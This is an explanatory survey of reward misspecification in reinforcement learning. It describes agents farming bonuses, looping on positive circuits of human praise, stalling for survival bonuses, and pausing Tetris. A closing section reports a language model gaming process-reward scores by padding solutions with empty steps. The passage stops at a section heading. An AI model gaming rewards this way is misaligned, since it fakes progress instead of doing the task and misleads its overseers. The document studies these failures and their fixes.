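In Kangaroo, it can be hard to tell a bad reward from poor exploration. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 20 million frames and averaged the results over three runs. The agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, and they scored relatively high without completing a level.

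Delfosse and colleagues attribute the loop to the reward, because punching monkeys brings more points in total than climbing up to save the joey. Toromanoff and colleagues mention Kangaroo as a failure of exploration as well as a loop. Their list of scores gives some support to the exploration explanation, with 3,035 for a beginner and 1,424,600 for the record, though it doesn't show how the record holder played. Delfosse and colleagues' agents completed the level after the team added a reward based on the distance between the kangaroo and the joey. This result fits both explanations, because such a reward increases the return from climbing and also shows the agent where to go.

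### Farming in recent experiments

An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) comes close to directly testing how renewal affects farming. It uses DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent's reward depends on needs that grow back over time, including needs to grasp, explore and open things. Some agents learned to satisfy the need to grasp by repeatedly picking up and dropping an object, while their needs to explore and open stayed near the maximum.

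More agents did this when the needs grew back faster. At growth rates of 1/640 and 1/160, none of 20 training runs produced a farmer. At 1/60, 4 out of 20 did, rising to 9 in each of two rounds at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. The difference between 1/60 and 1/40 could be due to chance (p = 0.088), but the overall rise is large. This pattern fits the invented boat race, where circling was worthwhile only while the targets kept coming back at full value.

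Reward functions written by language models can also contain bonuses that an agent can farm. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) includes rewards that GPT-4o wrote to teach an agent separate skills in the game Kangaroo. One gives 0.1 for every step on which the kangaroo moves up and nothing for moving down, the same flaw as in the bicycle's bonus. Another gives 0.5 whenever the number of fruits falls, and 0.2 for every step that the kangaroo is at the bell that makes the fruits grow back. An agent could collect these rewards by going up and down the same ladder, or by standing at the bell. It might not do so in training, especially as a higher-level controller is supposed to choose between the skills.

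For larger models, the evidence is more anecdotal. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. They argue that models trained on internet-scale data still exploit badly specified objectives, and that their abilities can make the problem worse. A collection of striking cases supports the claim that this still happens, but it can't establish how often it happens or how much of it is point farming.

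### Whether the agent did anything wrong

The boat did exactly what the score rewarded. Krakovna and colleagues accept this when researchers use a game to test how well an algorithm pursues a given objective, and even consider finding a loophole a good sign. Exploiting a loophole is a problem when somebody wants the intended outcome.

The intended outcome isn't always obvious, either. The documentation that Delfosse and colleagues quote for Kangaroo is about reaching the joey. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes the object of the same game as scoring "as many points as you can" during the rescue. An agent that keeps punching monkeys for points meets the scoring part of that objective but not the rescue.

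But although the reply shows that the agent pursued the score, the score was the wrong thing to train on in CoastRunners. OpenAI wanted to measure how well agents race, and a boat that never finishes shouldn't get the highest score on a racing benchmark. The reply doesn't work for Bank Heist, because the looping agent scored badly.

### The remedies and how they fared

Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI proposed three remedies. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course. People could evaluate the agent's episodes, and even very little feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, such as one for finishing the race. OpenAI warned that this inference could also go wrong, because an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty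 for leaving the road might assume that leaving the road matters little where the stakes are much higher. In the post, OpenAI did not report testing any of these remedies on the boat.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later tested agents that learned from both demonstrations and people's choices between short clips of play. The combination worked better than either alone, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Agents still sometimes exploited the learned reward, but this persisted only when the researchers stopped collecting feedback. When people kept judging new clips, they could correct the reward after an agent found a loophole.

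Marklund and colleagues describe two loops from the same study. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but the learned reward was high at the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, which earned learned reward but no game points. Marklund and colleagues attribute such loops to how people choose between clips. People favour a clip that ends with the agent close to success because they expect success to follow. The usual training method does not account for that expectation and assigns the reward to the position itself, so the agent can earn it by staying there.

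## Human trainers whose praise taught agents to avoid the goal

The loops in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye came from a reward that a program inferred from people's choices between clips. People can also reward an agent directly while they watch it act. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015) studies agents that learn only from this kind of reward. It shows that ordinary praise for good moves can make avoiding the goal an agent's best policy.

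In four of the six experiments, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the robot made one move about every 0.8 seconds. One key gave a reward of 1 and another a punishment of −1, and pressing a key repeatedly sent a stronger signal. A program credited each key press to the moves just before it and learned to predict the trainer's reward for any move on any square. The robot planned its route using these predictions as its reward. In the basic version, it recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, so its policy was always close to optimal for the reward it had learned so far.

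### Why praise can outweigh the goal

Trainers generally give more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 people did so during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone also reexamined data on 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included the trainers of eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

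When most feedback is positive, the feedback along some route that returns to its starting square is likely to add up to a positive total. Knox and Stone call such a route a positive circuit. An agent can repeat it indefinitely, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise.

Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for every move towards the water and nothing for a move away. An agent one square from the water can enter it or step back and forth forever. With discount factor γ, stepping back and forth is worth γ/(1 − γ²), so the reward for entering the water has to be larger than that. The threshold is about 1.4 at γ = 0.7, 4.7 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99, where the trainer would have to press the reward key about fifty times for that one move. At γ = 1, no finite reward is enough.

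### The further the agents looked ahead, the worse they did

Knox and Stone first tested this with the car, which has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took 19 models of human reward, each based on one trainer's key presses, and had an agent learn from each model at 15 discount factors (γ). Each attempt ended when the car reached the goal or after 400 steps. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top. With γ = 0.99, 18 models led to that result. At γ = 1, the agents drove well at first and then got worse with more training. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents, and all five were driving in circuits.

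The trainers in that experiment had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have treated other agents differently. So in the second experiment, people trained the robot in the maze at the discount factor being tested. Training ended once the robot had found the water five times or made 300 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each of five discount factors.

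Success fell as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone show the rates only in a chart, but their significance tests fit these counts of robots that found the water all five times: 10 of 10 at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

The robots that never found the water had received more praise relative to punishment than those that did. At each discount factor γ, a single ratio of reward to punishment separated the two groups. This threshold fell as γ rose, so trainers had to be more sparing with praise the further ahead the agent looked.

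Some trainers seem to have noticed the problem. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, but most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Still, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who mostly punished.

A trainer could avoid positive circuits by giving only punishment, since the agent would head for the water to make the punishment stop. Knox and Stone reject this as a general fix because it works only if every way the episode can end is a goal. If a pit also ends the episode and is closer than the water, constant punishment drives the agent into the pit.

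### Considering only immediate approval

One repair is to discount future praise so strongly that it hardly counts. An agent with γ = 0 chooses the move it expects the trainer to praise most right now, so later praise gives it no reason to prefer a loop. This approach has some justification. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, conjecture that people already consider long-term consequences when they judge a move. For example, a checkers trainer may punish a move that loses no piece immediately but will lead to trouble later. An agent that also adds up future praise may then count some consequences twice.

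Most earlier studies of human reward had already moved towards this repair, using a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas programmed rewards rarely come with a γ below 0.9. One study used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent of its value.

The drawback of an agent that considers only immediate approval is that the trainer has to guide every step. The agent can learn which move to make on each square, but it can't use the location of the goal to work out a route by itself. If the trainer has given no feedback in some part of the maze, the agent has little basis for choosing a move there.

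### Continuing after the goal

The other repair still has the agent value long-term reward, but changes what happens at the goal. In the third experiment, the robot returned to the start whenever it found the water, and the agent treated everything that followed as part of the same task, so finding the water let it earn more praise. This has the same effect as giving the agent a final reward equal to the praise it can expect from starting again.

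In the example with a reward of 1 for each forward move, stepping back and forth earns 1 every two moves, while repeating the full route earns 1 every move. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 100 for repeating the full route and about 50 for stepping back and forth.

The experiment had 107 trainers after exclusions. The robot found the water five times in 14 of 20 cases with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, 19 of 23 with 0.99 and 12 of 23 with 1. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the discount factors below 1, and trainers who gave more praise no longer had less success.

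Agents that looked further ahead had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone tested the successful agents from ten starting squares off the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten. They then blocked the usual route near the water. Nine of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 moves, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1 and none at 0 or 0.7.

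Continuing the task also has a drawback, because it relies on good planning. An agent can update the value of all 30 squares many times per move, but this isn't feasible in a large environment. Many learning algorithms mainly update the values of situations close to the agent's current one. When Knox and Stone used such a planner at γ = 0.99, the median number of moves before the robot first found the water rose from 70 to 250. Continuing the task was no longer clearly better than ending it at the goal.

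They suspect that praise caused this problem too. Every square starts with a value of 0, so praise makes visited squares look better than the rest, and the agent keeps going back to them. It may then never learn that the full route is worth more. Continuing the task had a similar limit for the car. It improved the car's results at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99, but performance was still especially poor above 0.9.

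The last experiment, with 59 trainers, added a pit closer to the start than the water. At γ = 0.99, the agent with the full planner did best when the task continued after the agent reached the water or the pit. When reaching either one ended the episode, the agent with the weaker planner was more successful than the one with the full planner (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone think the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. Better planning can therefore make an agent worse at a task if it is planning for the wrong reward.

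Even a perfect planner can prefer a loop in a continuing task if the praise is uneven. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 3 for each of the last four moves of the route and 1 for each of the 15 before them. The full route averages about 1.4 per move, but stepping back and forth near the water averages 1.5.

### What trainers mean by praise

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found that trainers create positive circuits even when they don't favour praise over punishment. They asked people to teach virtual dogs to follow a garden path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. In the first experiment, 39 participants judged 24 separate moves on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Their average feedback was close to zero, but the feedback from 36 of them contained at least one positive circuit.

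Ho and colleagues argue that people use praise to tell the learner that a move was correct. A learner that interprets praise this way can work out the whole route from it, but one that tries to collect as much praise as possible may walk back and forth along the path.

In the experiment, 180 people trained dogs controlled by different algorithms. Participants could teach the whole task when the algorithm treated feedback as a message. When it maximised reward, the dogs learned to stay on the path but often didn't enter the house. The trainers had ten rounds to notice this, but there was no evidence that they praised these dogs less for the steps along the way.

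People also keep praising steps that the learner has mastered. In another experiment, a dog was programmed to improve and then follow the correct route on seven simulated days in a row. Participants gradually praised the intermediate steps less but didn't stop entirely.

### Experts who judge states one by one

People who know reinforcement learning well can make a similar mistake when they write a reward function. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed 30 people, mostly doctoral students, with research experience or in-depth coursework in the field. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a small grid world.

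The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The experts had to set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Most experts (83 per cent) ranked the four combinations by how good each was by itself. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would be in each state. The final reward functions of 53 per cent failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of food and water, the policy that was optimal under those rewards did worse than it should.

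One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being thirsty was worse than being hungry. The resulting rewards were 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. These rewards make drinking forever the optimal policy. At the water, the agent reliably earns about 0.3 per step. If it leaves to find food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food could be nine steps away, and the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only about 39 per cent. The agent loops because it can keep collecting the reward for drinking with little risk, not because looping postpones the end of the episode, which always lasts 200 steps.

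Booth and colleagues consider this neglect of accumulation the main cause of the faulty rewards. They base this on what participants said while working, and didn't test whether different instructions would have helped. The percentages imply that at least nine of the 25 experts who judged states one by one still wrote a reward that worked for every placement, so this habit doesn't always lead to a faulty reward.

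One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could make the agent collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. The participant still set that reward to 0.5, and when food and water were in opposite corners, the agent's optimal policy was to remain hungry but not thirsty.

Ninety-seven per cent of the experts added shaping rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward for not being hungry. Most also tried several reward functions, but a test could easily miss the fault because the program placed food and water at random for each new agent. Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 worked when the food and water were in the closest corners, but only 14 worked when they were furthest apart.

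## Simulated robots and imitators paid for staying alive

The agent in Booth and colleagues' grid world kept drinking because every step at the water brought a reward. Designers of simulated robots often reward every step deliberately, giving the robot a fixed survival bonus for each time step on which it has not fallen. A fall ends the episode. Designers want the bonus to teach balance, but the robot can collect all of it by standing still.

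### Standing still for a thousand steps

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes this problem in a set of walking tasks that researchers use to compare learning methods. The Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid tasks include a survival bonus. In Humanoid the bonus is 5 per step, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps receives 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it falls forward at the end, it receives slightly more than 5,000.

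Earlier studies measured how fast a method learns the Humanoid task by counting the episodes it needs to reach a reward of 2,500 or 5,280. A motionless robot easily passes the first threshold and comes close to the second. Mania and colleagues didn't consider either threshold a meaningful measure of walking, so they used 6,000.

Their own method changes a policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, runs an episode with each version, and moves the policy towards the better one. With the survival bonus, it found policies that stood still for a thousand time steps. A robot learning to walk has to try leaning and stepping, and many early attempts end in a fall. On Humanoid, a fall at time step 100 forfeits 4,500 in bonuses, and the reward for a few clumsy steps forward can't make up for that.

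Mania and colleagues call the motionless policies "likely local optima", meaning that any small change makes them worse, although a very different policy would do better. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only to evaluate the finished policies. A robot therefore earned nothing for standing still but something for moving forward, even if it then fell. The best Humanoid policies trained this way averaged over 11,500, more than twice the reward for standing still. In 100 runs per task, the method succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded in 20 per cent of runs. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

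So a better policy than standing still existed even with the bonus, but the bonus made it hard to find. Mania and colleagues suspect that the tasks' designers added the bonus to help methods that choose actions partly at random, which keep the robot moving anyway.

Robot researchers still use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant reward at every step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. In *ROOT* (2026), a language model proposes reward functions, and the model's instructions include a warning that a policy that survives at low forward speed is "alive but not moving". In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), robots stopped in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. They never crossed when their only incentive to move was the usual reward for matching a commanded speed. A stopped robot can still earn the reward for upright posture, which probably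 made stopping more attractive. The researchers added a bonus for forward speeds close to the command.

### The sign of the reward per step

Wanting to keep the total positive makes sense, because a negative reward per step can be just as harmful. Suppose a robot has at most 100 steps, with a goal 40 steps away and a pit 5 steps away. Reaching either one ends the episode, and rewards are not discounted.

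| What the robot does | +0.1 per step, goal worth 5 | −0.1 per step, goal worth 5 | +0.1 per step, goal worth 0 | −0.1 per step, goal worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 9 | 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Reaches the goal on the last step | 15 | −5 | 10 | −10 |
| Never reaches the goal or the pit | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Falls into the pit | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With a bonus of +0.1 per step, an agent that goes straight to a goal worth 5 gets less total reward than one that never arrives. The best policy is to reach the goal on the last step, as in the checking task with a time limit.

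At −0.1 per step, going straight to a goal worth 5 is best, but a robot in training can't do that reliably. If it goes straight to the goal in a fraction p of its attempts and wanders until time runs out in the others, its average return is 11p − 10. Until p exceeds about 86 per cent, the robot does better by ending the episode in the pit. If the goal were 60 steps away, the return for reaching it would be −1, and the pit would be the best choice even for a robot that always went straight there.

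*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same effect in a simulated pendulum. Each step adds a penalty and leaving the permitted range ends the episode, which creates a false optimum where the pendulum leaves the range as soon as possible. The paper argues that earlier work hadn't stressed this danger enough, although survival bonuses were already common.

Adding a constant to every reward matters only because episodes differ in length. Adding 0.2 per step to the table's second column gives the first, and the longest episodes gain the most. If every episode lasted 100 steps, each total would rise by 20 and the ranking would stay the same.

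Some designers use this effect deliberately. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends the episode when a character falls and gives it zero reward for the remaining time. *CaT* (2024) teaches legged robots to respect constraints by cutting their future rewards when they violate one, with larger cuts for worse violations. Both methods require future rewards to be positive. If they were negative, losing them would be a benefit, so the characters would learn to fall and the robots would learn to violate constraints.

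### A classifier's score as the reward

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent can receive a survival bonus that nobody intentionally wrote. The agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator takes an action and the situation in which it occurred, and estimates the probability, D, that the action came from the expert. The agent gets more reward for actions with a higher D, so it learns to act in ways that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's.

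Researchers commonly use one of two formulas to turn D into a reward:

−log(1 − D), which is never negative, and

log D, which is never positive.

An action with D = 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.3 under the first formula and −0.1 under the second. An action with D = 0.1 gets about 0.1 and −2.3. Both formulas rank the first action higher, but the first formula rewards even an action quite unlike the expert's, and the second penalises even a good imitation. The demonstrations affect only the size of each reward, not its sign. The agent gets no separate reward for reaching the goal, and the usual programs give zero for everything after the episode ends. As in the table's last two columns, a positive reward therefore favours staying and a negative one favours the pit.

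*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. The expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent goes back to the first state once before it finishes. An optimal classifier trained on the two routes gives D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second and D = 2/3 for the step to the goal. The step back never occurs in the demonstrations, so it earns about zero. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44. As with the bicycle, the agent loses almost nothing by moving back.

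Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when an agent earns more by looping forever than by finishing its task. They assume a perfect classifier that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and zero for any other. An agent that follows the expert until the last step, then alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, earns more than the expert if the discount factor γ is above about 0.618. The same threshold applies when a person praises every step towards a goal, if the final step earns no more than the others.

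Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much of an agent's success could come from the reward's sign alone. They replaced the trained classifier with an untrained one that always gave D = 0.5, so the positive formula gave every step the same reward. Without any demonstrations to learn from, the agent reached a reward of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed an agent that had learned to copy the demonstrated actions directly. A fairly good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned anything from the expert.

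The same formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. Even with 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality, the agent trained with the positive formula completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

### A reward for the state after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by no longer assuming that the state after the end is worth zero. They add this state, marked by an extra input, to the demonstrations and to the agent's own episodes, and have the classifier score it like any other. If the expert always finishes and the agent keeps looping, this state appears mostly in the demonstrations, so the classifier gives it a high D and finishing earns more reward.

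The value of the last step becomes its own reward plus γr/(1 − γ), where r is the learned reward for each step spent in the state after the end. If r is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, this adds 9.9. A last step that earns 0.1 is then worth 10, the same as earning 0.1 per step forever, so the agent no longer loses anything by finishing. With this fix, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. The fix doesn't conflict with Grześ's rule that the final score must be zero, because that rule applies to bonuses that are differences between scores, and a classifier's reward doesn't have that form.

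Jena and colleagues object that the repair may fail if an episode can end in several ways. If most of the expected reward comes from the state after the end, an agent may do almost as well by ending the episode wrongly. They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. Both their version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method and the negative formula settled on inferior policies in the worlds with wrong endings. They averaged only three runs, and their version of the method used a different learning algorithm from the original, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original would have done.

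Their alternative is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when D is below it. The rewards for a step that looks like the expert's and a step that doesn't then roughly cancel, so the agent gains nothing by looping. Jena and colleagues prove this for a perfect classifier that gives equal and opposite rewards for right and wrong actions.

Real classifiers don't keep this balance. Kostrikov and colleagues had pointed out that a classifier can easily recognise an untrained agent, so most of the agent's early rewards under this formula are negative and it learns to end the episode. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in simulated traffic, where a vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. An earlier project had added 5 to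 every reward to stop vehicles from ending their episodes early. But rewards fall as the classifier becomes more accurate, and the addition stays the same, so vehicles have less reason to avoid a crash.

Konstantinidis and colleagues instead choose a target for the average reward and, in each round of training, add whatever constant is needed to reach it. The constant acts as a self-adjusting survival bonus, which suits a simulation where episodes end in crashes. If arriving at a destination also ended the episode, a positive target could encourage vehicles to delay arriving.

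### What an agent learns from a time limit

The robot in the table could earn 15 by reaching the goal on its last step, but it would have to know which step was last. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compares agents that receive the remaining time as an input with agents that don't.

Suppose an agent stands still and earns 0.1 per step for 100 steps, without discounting. An agent with a clock can learn that its position is worth 10 at the start and 0.1 on the last step. An agent without a clock can't tell the steps apart, so its best single estimate is the average, 5.05, which is about half the true value at the start and fifty times that at the end. When Pardo and colleagues had agents balance a pole, the value estimates of the agent with a clock fell as time ran out, while those of the agent without one stayed constant.

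Not knowing how much time is left can change the best policy available to an agent. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1. Jumping puts it in a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. An agent with a clock can learn to jump on the last step, but an agent without one does best by never jumping if episodes last more than a few steps.

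On Hopper, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, gaining some extra distance. With γ = 1, the agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus. Mania and colleagues' robots also stood still, but they learned by a different method.

Such a last-second dive is useful only if the time limit is part of the task. Researchers often set a limit only to restart the robot in varied situations, and want it to keep walking indefinitely. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the training program distinguish a time-out from a real ending, such as a fall. The program values the last step before a fall at its reward alone, but after a time-out it adds γ times the estimated value of the state the robot had reached, as if the episode had continued. An agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for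 at least a million steps.

This correction doesn't remove the incentive to stall. If standing still forever is worth more than finishing, the agent learns that more accurately.

### Stalling without a survival bonus

An agent may also stall because moving or losing is penalised. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) trains a legged robot to be at a target when the episode ends. The main reward comes only near the end, while penalties apply throughout and are larger when the robot walks. With discounting, the robot benefits from waiting before it walks. The researchers added a penalty for stalling to prevent this.

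The best-known case of stalling to avoid a loss comes from a program that played Nintendo games. In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Murphy (2013) recorded himself briefly playing each game. His program searched the recording for numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, such as the score or the player's position, and treated any increase as progress. It then tried sequences of button presses in a simulated console and chose those that led to the most progress.

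In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces badly and didn't complete any lines. Placing a piece earned a few points, which probably counted as progress, so the program was rewarded for dropping pieces quickly. It paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and never resumed. The program had also paused Bubble Bobble, for about a thousand frames, but eventually found a good sequence of moves, resumed and killed three monsters. In Tetris, the screen was nearly full, and the search had no comparable sequence of moves to find.

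Murphy's Tetris program may have accidentally given itself a survival bonus, although he gave no reward for continuing and people usually tell the story as a case of avoiding a loss. He writes that paused states in Bubble Bobble probably looked like modest progress, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. The numbers his program picked out for Tetris also seem to have included frame counters. If any of these kept rising during the pause, they would have rewarded the program for staying in the game.

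## Language models paid for every reasoning step

Like a simulated robot with a survival bonus, a language model rewarded for every reasoning step can collect more reward by continuing, whether or not the extra steps help solve the problem.

A language model learning to solve maths problems usually gets an outcome reward, where a program compares its final answer with the known one and rewards a match. This doesn't show which of perhaps twenty steps was wrong, so researchers have trained separate models, called process reward models (PRMs), to score each step. PRMs are good at picking the best of many finished solutions, but using their scores as training rewards has proved much harder.

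### How a process reward model scores a step

A PRM reads the problem and the solution up to the step being scored, and usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the reasoning so far is to be correct.

To learn this, the PRM needs examples of correct and incorrect steps. People can label them by hand, but this is expensive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled steps automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They took solutions written by a language model, cut each one off after every step, and had the model complete it eight times from there. If at least one completion reached the right answer, the last step before the cut counted as correct.

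This test shows whether a solution can still succeed after a step, not whether the step was useful. An empty step can pass if the steps before it were sound, because the model can still finish the solution from there.

The simplest way to train on the scores is to add them up. If s_k is the score of step k and the solution has K steps, the return is

α(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) + outcome reward,

where α (alpha) sets the weight of the step scores. Gao and colleagues used a weight of 1 and gave 5 for a correct answer. Six unnecessary steps that score 0.9 each therefore bring in 5.4, more than the reward for solving the problem. Even a step that the PRM considers almost certainly wrong adds a little, because its score can't fall below zero.

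### A solution worth 146.42

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This common algorithm limits how much the model changes in each update. Before this training, the model solved 24.90 per cent of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Training with the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.58 per cent. With the summed step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16 per cent after one pass through the training problems, less than half its starting level, and fell further in later passes.

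The solutions meanwhile grew much longer. In one example, the problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model wrote steps that named tasks without carrying them out, such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". These scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's total return was 146.42. Each step can earn at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, so the model must have written at least 142 steps.

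Gao and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model, which scores the whole solution once, at the end. Adding its score to the outcome reward gave an accuracy of 30.57 per cent, practically the same as without it. Using a learned score therefore wasn't enough to cause the damage, and this one didn't reward the model for writing more steps.

Rescaling the step scores with a standard normalisation only delayed the collapse. Accuracy fell from 29.66 per cent after two passes to 12.36 per cent after five.

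### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for step k = min(s_k − η, 0).

No step can now earn a positive reward, so adding steps can't raise the return. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 gets -0.68. But the threshold has to suit the scores. At 0.95, even a step that scores 0.9 gets -0.05, which gives the model a small reason to leave out useful steps.

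The other repair, Delta, rewards a step with the difference between its own score and the next one:

- Each step before the last two earns s_k − s_(k+1).
- The last step but one earns its full score, s_(K−1).
- The last step earns nothing from the PRM, only the outcome reward.

As with potential-based shaping, the middle terms cancel. In a solution of at least two steps, only s_1, the score of the first step, remains. The following table gives the total from step scores when every step scores 0.9 and α = 1.

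| Rule | 5 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip, threshold 0.95 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Clip and Delta each prevented the collapse. Training with the outcome reward alone reached 30.58 per cent on MATH, compared with 30.30 per cent when Clip was also used, 30.68 with Delta and 31.44 with both.

These gains are small. Gao and colleagues tested the combination on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models always chose the most probable next word, their scores ranged from 0.42 percentage points lower to 0.86 points higher than with the outcome reward alone. When they chose words partly at random, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models trained on the rewards in the three later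 studies in this section also had at most 7 billion parameters, so none of these results comes from training models as large as those leading companies now deploy.

### Delta still favours one more step

Delta's total reward doesn't depend on how many steps the model writes, but training credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward, on the assumption that a step can't change rewards the model has already received.

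Gao and colleagues prove that, under Delta, this credit is αs_k plus the outcome reward for every step except the last, which gets the outcome reward alone. They present this as an advantage because the scores of later steps don't affect the credit. They don't discuss what happens when the model has solved the problem and can either state the answer or write an unnecessary step first. Stating the answer gets a credit of 5. An unnecessary step that scores 0.9 gets a credit of 5.9 if the correct answer still follows. Counted from this point onward, the reward therefore still favours another step over ending, and the same comparison recurs after every step.

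An extra step leaves the total unchanged because it reduces the reward of the step before it. If the model answers at once, the previous step is second to last and keeps its full score. If the model adds a step, the new step gains 0.9 and the previous one loses 0.9. The model has already written the previous step, so training doesn't count that loss against the decision to continue. Potential-based shaping with a final score of zero avoids this problem because the future bonuses add up to the same amount whether the agent continues or stops.

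The incentive to pad is much weaker under Delta than under the sum. A model that never answers gets a credit of at most 1 for any step, far less than the 5 for a correct answer, so padding is worthwhile only if the model eventually answers. Accuracy held up in the Delta run, so the incentive evidently did not do much harm.

Gao and colleagues' combined version applies Clip before Delta, which removes this incentive. The clipped scores are never positive, so an unnecessary step can't get more credit than stating the answer. This may be a better reason to combine the two than the slightly higher accuracy.

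### Length penalties and averages

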